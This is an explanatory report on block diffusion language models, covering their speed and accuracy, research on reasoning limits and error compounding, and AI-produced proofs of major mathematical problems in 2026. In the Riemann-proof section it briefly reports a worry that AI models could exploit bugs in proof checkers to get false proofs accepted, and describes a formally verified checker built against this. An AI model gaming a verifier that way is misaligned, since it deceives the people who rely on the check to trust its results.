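DiffusionGemma is the Google model that Kuleshov and colleagues call Gemma Diffusion. According to the DiffusionGemma Team's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion for each token, because each layer selects a few of its many feed-forward parts. It uses random tokens as noise and writes in blocks of 256 tokens, so an answer of 1,024 tokens takes four blocks.

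1. The network reads the prompt once with a causal mask, and the program stores the keys and values.
2. The program fills the first block with 256 random tokens.
3. A forward pass gives a list of probabilities for each of the 256 positions. The program draws a token for each position, keeps the ones the network is most certain about and replaces the rest with new random tokens.
4. Step 3 repeats until the network is almost certain on average and its best guesses stay the same from one pass to the next. The limit is 48 passes, and the average is about 12.
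5. The network reads the finished block once with a causal mask, the program adds the result to the cache, and the next block begins.

Four blocks of 12 steps take 48 passes, and storing every block except the last takes three more. The model therefore writes the answer in 51 passes, or about 20 tokens per pass, while an autoregressive model needs 1,024 passes. Google measured an average of 19.7 tokens per pass over seven benchmarks.

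The rule in step 3 limits factorisation error. The program accepts tokens from lowest entropy to highest and stops once their entropies add up to more than 0.1. The joint entropy of the accepted tokens is at least as large as the largest single entropy among them, so their total correlation cannot exceed the sum of the other entropies, which the rule keeps at 0.1 or less.

In the earlier example of "New York" and "Los Angeles", each blank has an entropy of one bit, or 0.69 in the natural units that programs normally use. Accepting one word exceeds the program's budget, so it leaves the other position random. In the next pass, the second word is certain. The protection depends on how accurate the probabilities are, because a network that is confidently wrong about both words will pass the test.

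Each pass does far more work than an autoregressive one but takes only 3.2 times as long, because with a single user the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for many positions. At the measured 13.6 milliseconds each, the 51 passes take about 0.7 seconds. Gemma 4, the model Google made DiffusionGemma from, writes 204 tokens per second on the same hardware and would need five seconds for the same text.

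Within a block, a later pass can still replace a token that the program accepted earlier, but a finished block can't be changed. If the model detects a mistake in the first block while generating the third, it can only add a correction later in the text, as an autoregressive model would.

### What one step passes to the next

In a simple diffusion model, each denoising step passes only the current tokens to the next. Suppose the network gives "tired" 60% and "cold" 30% for some position, and the program puts a random token there because the prediction is too uncertain. The next step then has to work out both candidates again.

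DiffusionGemma keeps this information. It averages the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and passes the result through a small network of 7.8 million parameters into the next step. Researchers call this self-conditioning. Kuleshov and colleagues write that such connections greatly improve quality and speed. The connections also reduce the need for the additional blanks that the theory of masked diffusion requires.

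The program resets these vectors to zero at the start of each new block, and the network receives the earlier text only as finished tokens. The information that passes from one block to the next is therefore readable text, as in a chain of thought.

### One network or two

A denoising model can use separate networks to process finished text and denoise unfinished text. Kuleshov and colleagues describe designs in which a large encoder processes each finished block once and a small decoder runs at every denoising step. If the decoder were a quarter of the encoder's size, a block with 12 steps would take as much compute as four passes through the encoder, instead of the 13 needed if the encoder did both jobs.

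The larger released models save less than this, because their decoders are not light. DiffusionGemma uses the same weights for both jobs. TwoTower, by Reda and colleagues, uses two full copies of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters. They froze the first copy, which reads the finished text, and trained the second to denoise blocks of 16 tokens. Each layer of the second copy draws on the layer with the same number in the first. Only six of the 52 layers in each copy use attention, and 23 are state-space layers, so the network is a hybrid rather than a pure transformer. By NVIDIA's own measurements, TwoTower keeps 98.7% of the original's average score and generates text 2.42 times as fast, but it needs memory for a second set of weights.

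Reda and colleagues also tried training one set of weights for both jobs, using both objectives. After 167 billion tokens, its accuracy in diffusion mode was a relative 27% to 28% below the original's, while the separate networks had lost 6% to 11%.

Another group at NVIDIA found the opposite. Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, trained a single set of weights on the sum

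L = L_AR + 0.3 · L_diff

where L_AR is the loss for predicting the next token and L_diff the loss for filling in blanks within a block. Adding the autoregressive term raised the model's average score in diffusion mode from 62.8% to 70.3% on six tests of code and mathematics. The diffusion term did no harm in return. In a controlled comparison of instruction-tuned models, average accuracy in autoregressive mode was 63.2% without it and 63.6% with it.

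The negative result is less convincing than the positive one. Reda and colleagues found that continuing with ordinary autoregressive training also lowered scores, by 8% to 18%, so something in their set-up was damaging the network even without diffusion. The cause may be their peak learning rate, which was ten times that of Fu and colleagues. Sharing weights can evidently work, at least with gentle training.

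The TwoTower experiments also help explain why LLaDA2-flash, the model with 100 billion parameters, scored so badly on some tests when it wrote in blocks of 128 tokens. Reda and colleagues trained separate versions with different block sizes, and accuracy on mathematics fell only from 80.6% with blocks of 32 to 75.7% with blocks of 128. But when a version trained on blocks of 16 had to write larger ones, its GSM8K score fell from 89.8% to 61.7% with blocks of 32, and to 2.2% with blocks of 64. Using a different block size from the one in training can therefore do much more damage than large blocks themselves, and probably explains much of the drop in LLaDA2-flash's scores.

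### Drafting with one mode and checking with the other

The Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion models have 3, 8 or 14 billion parameters. Each can run in autoregressive or diffusion mode, or combine the two, which Fu and colleagues call self-speculation. Suppose the text so far is "The dog slept". In one pass, the diffusion mode drafts five tokens, "because it was cold" and a full stop. In a second pass, the autoregressive mode processes the whole draft in parallel and computes its own next token at each point. Its first three tokens match the draft, but its fourth is "tired" instead of "cold". The program keeps the three matching tokens and adds "tired", so two passes produce four tokens.

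If the autoregressive mode always takes its most probable token, the result is what it would have written alone, apart from small numerical differences, so the draft can save time but cannot improve the answer.

The model with 8 billion parameters produces an average of 6.82 tokens per cycle of drafting and checking, or 3.41 per pass. According to the *Nemotron Labs Diffusion 8B* model card, it generates 850 tokens per second this way on one NVIDIA GB200 processor, compared with 253 in autoregressive mode.

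Fu and colleagues also calculated how fast the diffusion mode could be with a perfect rule for accepting tokens. They let the model fill one blank at a time, then searched for the largest groups of blanks it could have filled at once without changing the outcome. The maximum was 6.02 tokens per pass with blocks of 32, while the usual confidence threshold reaches about three at comparable accuracy. About half of the possible speed is therefore lost because the threshold rejects predictions that are already good enough to accept.

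### Speed and accuracy of released models

Google compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 and with three other diffusion models. One was the Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion model with 14 billion parameters, which the table below leaves out. Mercury 2 is a commercial model from Inception, which has not disclosed its size. LLaDA 2.1 Flash is a successor to the model that Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled to 100 billion parameters. All figures in the table come from Google, and scores are in per cent:

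| | DiffusionGemma | Same weights, autoregressive | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 | LLaDA 2.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 80.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 | 68.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 48.9 | not tested |
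| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 45.0 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 | 375 |
| Average tokens per answer | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 | 3,882 | 4,371 |

(The speed for Gemma 4 includes help from a small drafting model.)

The second column is the most informative because it separates the effect of retraining from the effect of writing by diffusion. On AIME, DiffusionGemma scores 19 points less than Gemma 4. Retraining accounts for four of those points, since the new weights score lower even when they write one token at a time. The other 15 are lost when the same weights switch to diffusion. On LiveCodeBench, retraining accounts for most of the loss, and on school mathematics there is hardly any loss. DiffusionGemma also writes little more than half as many tokens as Gemma 4, and shorter reasoning alone could lower its scores on hard problems.

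The figures in the LLaDA column may be unreliable. A model that solves 80% of competition problems should not fail most of the school problems in GSM8K, and Zhong and colleagues measured 96.4% on that test for the previous version. Google ran the newer version in its fast mode, and the model's output may not have suited the test.

The speeds are not directly comparable either. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 ran on one H100 processor, and LLaDA on eight newer ones. Google estimated Mercury's speed from its public service, while Kuleshov and colleagues report more than 1,000 tokens per second. The figures for DiffusionGemma also vary. When Google released the model in June 2026, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, promised up to four times the usual speed, and NVIDIA's model card gives more than 1,100 tokens per second.

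Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion gives up much less accuracy for speed than DiffusionGemma does. According to Fu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version averages 63.2% over ten benchmarks in diffusion mode and 63.6% in autoregressive mode. Qwen3-8B, a comparable autoregressive model, scores 62.8%. At 14 billion parameters, the two modes score 66.5% and 67.5%. But in diffusion mode these models generate fewer than three tokens per pass, compared with about 20 for DiffusionGemma.

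The speed advantage also depends on how many people use the model at once. An autoregressive model can answer many users in the same pass, so it fetches its weights once for all of them. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 overtook DiffusionGemma in total output at about 32 simultaneous requests. Google had not yet tuned its software for large groups of requests, so that number could change.

### Images and text in one transformer

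In 2024 researchers at Meta introduced Transfusion, which trains one transformer on text by next-token prediction and on images by diffusion. Text tokens have a causal mask. The patches of an image can draw on one another in both directions, and on everything that came before the image. The training loss is the sum

L = L_text + λ · L_image

L_text is the usual next-token loss. L_image is the average squared difference between the noise added to the image and the noise the network predicts. The constant λ balances the two, and Meta set it to 5.

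The model uses a form of block diffusion in which only images are generated as blocks. It writes text one token at a time until it produces a marker that opens an image. The program then appends patches of pure noise, denoises them over many passes and returns to writing text.

Meta compared Transfusion with a design that converts images into discrete tokens and then predicts those one by one. Transfusion produced images of equal quality with much less computing power, and it was better at text when both used the same amount. However, it was slightly worse at text than a model trained on text alone. A successor called LMFusion learned to interpret and generate images without losing the text abilities of Meta's Llama 3, because it froze that model's weights and added separate ones for images. TwoTower later took a similar approach to denoising. The Transfusion and LMFusion experiments give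 no sign that learning to generate images improves a model's reasoning in words.

Text diffusion works reasonably well for reading images. Fu and colleagues attached an image encoder to their 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on eight sets of questions about pictures. It averaged 57.9% when it wrote its answers by diffusion and 59.5% when it wrote them autoregressively.

A combined model might also use pictures as working notes. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and the University of Cambridge trained a model to draw the board after every move in small grid puzzles. The drawings helped most on puzzles where descriptions of the board in words tended to be wrong. The model generated the drawings as discrete tokens, without diffusion. The experiment suggests that some intermediate results are easier to draw than to describe, but such small puzzles are weak evidence about harder problems.

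Kuleshov and colleagues list how best to combine text with continuous data as an open problem. Developers could convert both into shared tokens or run two kinds of diffusion inside one model. The shared-token approach has had an early success in ESM3, a protein model that denoises a protein's sequence, structure and function together.

### What changes for the limits

Writing blocks in order restores the serial depth of a chain of thought, because each block can build on the results of all earlier ones. In the five-cups example, merging 1,024 shuffles in pairs produces 1,023 intermediate results, which fit into four blocks of 256 tokens. The first two blocks hold the 512 results of the first round and take one denoising step each. The third holds the next 256 results and also takes one step. The fourth holds the remaining 255 and takes eight steps, one for each remaining round, because each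 round depends on the one before. Storing finished blocks takes three more passes, so the model needs 14 passes in total, compared with 1,024 for a chain of thought that replays every shuffle.

For about a million shuffles, the same method needs roughly 4,100 blocks and 8,200 passes. A chain of thought needs about a million passes, 128 times as many, while 20 rounds would be enough for a diffusion model with unlimited room in each block.

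A model that combines the two has the same upper limit on what it can compute as each of its parts. With polynomially many passes, a block diffusion model can solve exactly the problems in P. It can solve all of them because it can imitate a chain of thought by finalizing one token at a time. Adding images does not change this, because a picture is only another way to store intermediate results.

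Within a block, the extra passes can still help with problems that an autoregressive model approaches in the wrong order. Google asked both of its models to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, then had to correct itself after working through the steps. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to the right answer, −25, as it developed the reasoning later in the same block. This was a single example that Google chose, with the models' longer reasoning mode switched off, and an autoregressive model can normally reason before it answers.

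Being able to generate tokens in any order does not guarantee success either. DiffusionGemma solved no Sudoku puzzles until Google fine-tuned it on them, after which it solved 84%.

### More reasoning per hour

Supporters of diffusion reply that faster generation can make a model more capable. Kuleshov and colleagues argue that recent progress has come largely from longer reasoning and from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Both require generating tokens, so a faster model could reason for longer before a deadline or learn from more attempts in the same time. They draw a comparison with the transformer, which replaced recurrent networks partly because it used parallel hardware better during training.

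The figures for DiffusionGemma give the argument some support. At the speeds and lengths in the table, its average answer takes 2.7 seconds and Gemma 4's takes 24. In the time Gemma 4 takes to write one answer, DiffusionGemma could write almost nine and choose the best, or reason at much greater length, but so far it does neither. Google's final stage of training combined reinforcement learning with training the model to use fewer steps. This stage raised the average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by ten points and the number of tokens per pass from five to nearly 20, but it also cut the length of answers almost in half. The DiffusionGemma Team describes the shorter answers as a limitation, because the model misses the gains that longer reasoning usually brings.

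Diffusion models can also use extra time to denoise the same text for more steps. In one experiment that Kuleshov and colleagues describe, a remasking model's score for resemblance to human text rose from 0.40 at 1,024 steps to 0.66 at 4,096. An autoregressive model scored 0.76. For DiffusionGemma, steps beyond 48 per block add little benefit.

The case for using diffusion in reinforcement learning is weaker than the case for using it to answer one user quickly. Developers normally generate training attempts in large batches, which autoregressive models process faster. Diffusion would help mainly with the longest attempts, which keep a processor waiting after the others have finished. It would also help if better software moved the crossover well beyond 32 requests.

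According to Kuleshov and colleagues, nobody has trained a text diffusion model with the parameters, data and computing power of the leading autoregressive models. The comparisons so far involve models of at most about 100 billion parameters, many of which got their abilities from the autoregressive model they were built from.

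## Do trained models reason as well as their architecture allows?

Theorems about what a network can compute do not guarantee what a trained model will do. When a model gets a problem wrong, the network may be unable to compute a solution in the forward passes available. Training may instead have produced a poor method, even though different weights would work. Or the model may have learned a good method but made a mistake in applying it.

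A model that fails because it lacks expressive power needs more layers or a longer chain of thought. One that has learned a poor method needs different training, and one that makes slips needs some way of checking its work. Researchers can often identify the cause by keeping the architecture fixed and changing something else. For example, DiffusionGemma failed at Sudoku, but Google largely fixed this by fine-tuning the model on Sudoku puzzles, which shows that the architecture was not the obstacle.

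### Multiplication and composition

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on three tasks that break down into many small steps: multiplying whole numbers, working out from clues who lives in which house, and picking the numbers with the largest sum from a list without taking two adjacent numbers. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew.

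Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect at multiplying numbers of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every step. Correct answers were much more common when whole pieces of the calculation had appeared in the training data. The researchers concluded that the models matched familiar fragments instead of learning the procedure.

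They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a wrong answer becomes almost certain as problems get larger. Long multiplication produces one row for each digit of the second number, then adds the rows. Suppose a model gets each row wrong with a fixed probability ε but always adds correctly. As the second number gets longer, at least one wrong row becomes almost certain, and wrong rows almost never add up to the right total. If ε is 1% and errors are independent, all the rows are right 82% of the time when the second number has 20 digits and 13% of the time when it has 200. The proof assumes a constant ε and no checking, so it doesn't limit a model that checks its work.

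The architecture did not cause the failures, since multiplication is in TC0 and the numbers in the tests were short. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a network more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. They started training with the full working and gradually removed it. With ordinary training on questions and answers, the same network could not get beyond four digits.

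In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training leaves the network stuck on a method that ignores how distant digits affect one another. Adding the running sum as a training target was enough to get it unstuck.

Later models do far better than GPT-4 did on the puzzles about houses. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, LLaDA2-flash solved most of ZebraLogic, a collection of such puzzles.

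### Apple's puzzle study

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested models that write a long chain of thought before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It used four puzzles that could be made harder one piece at a time. In one of them, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.

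On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models led at medium difficulty, and beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds scored zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure made no real difference.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the tests were at fault. To solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, the models had to list 32,767 moves, which took more text than they were allowed to write. When they could instead write a short program that prints the moves, they did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Some puzzles in River Crossing, where pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross if the boat holds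 three, but the original study counted those cases as failures.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but the one about length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for ten disks takes roughly 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at ten disks even though they could write 64,000 tokens. The program is weak evidence of reasoning, since Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that was surely in the models' training data.

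Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models already broke down on River Crossing puzzles that do have solutions. They also tested the models on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar than Tower of Hanoi and needs fewer moves. Supplying the procedure didn't help there either.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the two disputed puzzles and found some support for each side. Models still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in small stages, so the length of the answer wasn't the only problem. But they easily solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when every case was solvable. These large puzzles are easier than they sound, because with more than five pairs they are solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and with such a boat a simple routine works for any number of pairs.

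A score of zero also doesn't show that a model lacks the method. Suppose it makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

The score collapses even though the model is just as accurate on each move. This doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter, which looks more like an effect of training.

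In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) later solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a small model without a long chain of thought. Each call received the current position and the strategy and returned a single move, and the program repeated the call until one answer led the others by a set margin. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the experiment tested how reliably the system could carry them out. It shows that software around a model can make execution reliable without a better network.

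### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, put the argument in its best-known form in 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones. If the errors are independent and nothing can undo them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

This falls exponentially with length, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix it.

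A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will get 1,000 steps in a row right about 37% of the time, if no errors are corrected. If checking repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and all 1,000 steps succeed about 90% of the time. With this lower error rate, the model could take 10,000 steps and still get them all right about 37% of the time. A model can go back over earlier steps in its chain of thought, and a diffusion model that can revise its tokens can correct the current block.

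The formula is too optimistic in one respect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the facts they needed for a long task, so only execution could fail. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the text. Larger models did this too. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected and could complete far longer tasks.

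With a perfect checker, a model can retry until its answer is correct, so errors only add time. Suppose each of 1,000 steps succeeds 90% of the time. If the checker tests every step and the model repeats the ones that fail, the model needs about 1,111 step attempts in total. If the checker can test only the finished chain, the model produces a correct one about once in 10^46 attempts at the whole chain.

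The argument therefore matters more for some tasks than for others. A computer can check each line of a formal proof and test each part of a program, but nobody can test a step of a ten-year business plan that way.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Much of the progress in reasoning models came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer of each attempt. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) investigates whether this training gives a model new methods or only makes it use its existing ones more often.

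They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises one probability to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%, which makes the model much more useful even though it can solve fewer problems.

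Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than base models with one attempt at a problem, but that the base models matched or outperformed them with many. This held across several model families and training algorithms. The researchers concluded that the base models already had the trained models' reasoning paths.

A model given many attempts at a problem may get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses contain the right one about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions and usually found at least one with valid reasoning. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests.

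Later work shows that the result depends on how the model is trained. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another method, which uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Since the new ideas came from the teacher, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning alone mostly makes the model's existing methods more reliable.

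The distinction between new and existing abilities also becomes meaningless if k is large enough, because any model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any proof. A base model that needs 10^100 attempts to write a proof has no practical ability to write it.

### Internal models of the world

A model can answer correctly either by keeping track of the situation or by using many learned shortcuts, and the difference becomes apparent when circumstances change.

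In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of Othello, a board game, played with random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of moves, such as "E3, D3, C4", and was given no information about the board or rules. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

The researchers then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal vectors. The probe was wrong for only 1.7% of squares. To test whether the transformer uses this board state, they edited the vectors to flip a piece, and the predicted moves changed to those legal on the edited board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later found that the transformer records each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or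 white, and that a linear formula is enough to read the board, without a second network.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost every turn the models proposed was possible. To test whether the models had a coherent map, the researchers compared routes that end at the same corner. The same turns should be available next whichever route was taken, but the models often allowed different turns depending on the route. The map the researchers reconstructed from the models' output contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

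The faulty map reduced accuracy only when the model had to take a detour. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of the turns, the accuracy of a model trained on shortest routes fell from almost 100% to about two thirds. A model trained on random routes stayed much more accurate. Likewise, an Othello network trained on random games did much better on these tests than one trained on championship games. The architecture was the same each time, so the difference came from the training data. Random play and random routes reach situations that experts avoid, which makes shortcuts that work only in common situations less useful in training.

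The gap between prediction and understanding also appears in physics. In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one set of planets to another.

Diffusion models of video have similar weaknesses. Bingyi Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained them on simulated balls that roll, fall and collide, so they could measure every error exactly. The models were nearly perfect at speeds within the training range and much worse outside it, and neither larger models nor more data of the same kind closed the gap. In cases not covered by the training data, the models imitated the most similar training example,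 giving colour more weight than shape. When all balls in training had one colour and all squares another, the models turned a ball in the squares' colour into a square.

New combinations of familiar objects were easier to learn. When the number of combinations in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of physically wrong videos fell from 67% to 10%.

Commercial video models train on far more varied material. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) had Google's models solve small mazes by generating a video of the route. Given ten attempts at each maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of them at least once, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. However, mazes test visual planning more than they test knowledge of physical laws.

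### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. Producing those proofs is a much harder test of long reasoning than solving puzzles with disks.

| Problem | What the proof establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | The zeros of the zeta function that govern the primes all lie on one line | The "extended" hypothesis for a wider family of functions |
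| VP and VNP | No arithmetic circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent of a matrix | Whether P equals NP |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Multiplying two large n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer | Whether the method is fast at practical sizes |
| Yang–Mills existence | A quantum theory of the strong force's carriers is mathematically well defined | The "mass gap", the other half of the prize problem |

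The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given limit can stray from its expected value. Mathematicians had long known that the relevant zeros lie less than 1/2 from the critical line. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an earlier AI result reduced this distance to at most 3/8.

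On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof that he had developed with the company's model Claude. It is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The method also proves the generalized hypothesis, which covers many related functions.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly this statement, and that several separate checkers accept the proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

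Relying on a single proof checker would have been riskier than in earlier years. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people began to worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner therefore built a checker that is formally proven never to accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*).

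The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic version of P versus NP, and it concerns two ways to combine the entries of a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for an n × n table are similar but have n! terms. A computer can still find the determinant quickly, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n steps.

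Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof requires a circuit for the permanent to have a size of at least

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. Since n^k equals exp(k · log n), this eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. It is still far below 2^n, so the true difficulty of the permanent remains unknown. OpenAI's own proof, released on the same day, has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both come with Lean code.

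The faster method of matrix multiplication was one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released on October 6. Aaronson, on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), notes that it works completely differently from earlier methods. With the new method, doubling the matrices' size multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. A second paper in November proved that no method can have a lower exponent. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

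On October 26, OpenAI released its computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but objected that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relies on.

### How much people contributed

Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for months. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he brought together two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the right setting for the full problem. By his account, Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps, including one that amazed him, about how long a certain chain of constructions had to be. He writes that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

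Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also reports that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required an expert guide.

The proof about VP and VNP needed much less human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. So even if Marcus is right about the Riemann hypothesis, these systems do not always need a human guide, although people still chose the problem and built the formal tools.

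Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

The release contains solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model was given about 4,000, so it made publishable progress on about 9%. That is an extraordinary rate for research problems, especially since most of the results came from one prompt each. But the rate depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose, and it counts partial progress as success.

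### What the proofs refute

The results contradict the claim that language models can only repeat reasoning from their training data, because there was no existing proof to repeat. A weaker claim is that models only recombine known techniques. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), says that the Riemann proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But most human proofs also combine existing techniques, and some of the new proofs do more than that.

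Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge considers the advance on VP and VNP far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for much of her career, told Aaronson that it uses a completely new and bizarre construction. Marcus writes that, as far as he has heard, the Riemann proof introduces no new techniques, but Alpöge describes new ideas from Fourier analysis at its core.

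The proofs also refute the strong form of LeCun's argument. If each line of a 17.4-million-line proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and nothing caught the errors, the whole proof would have about a three-in-100-million chance of being correct. Those odds don't apply to a system that can check its lines and repair them. The proofs likewise refute the idea that reasoning must break down after a few hundred steps, as it seemed to in Apple's tests.

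They leave the weaker version of the compounding argument intact, because Lean is the kind of checker that makes errors harmless. Marcus stresses this point. Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that the Riemann proof builds on, contains more than two million lines that people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. OpenAI's release contains a small example of what can happen without a checker. Only about 45% of the papers had Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error.

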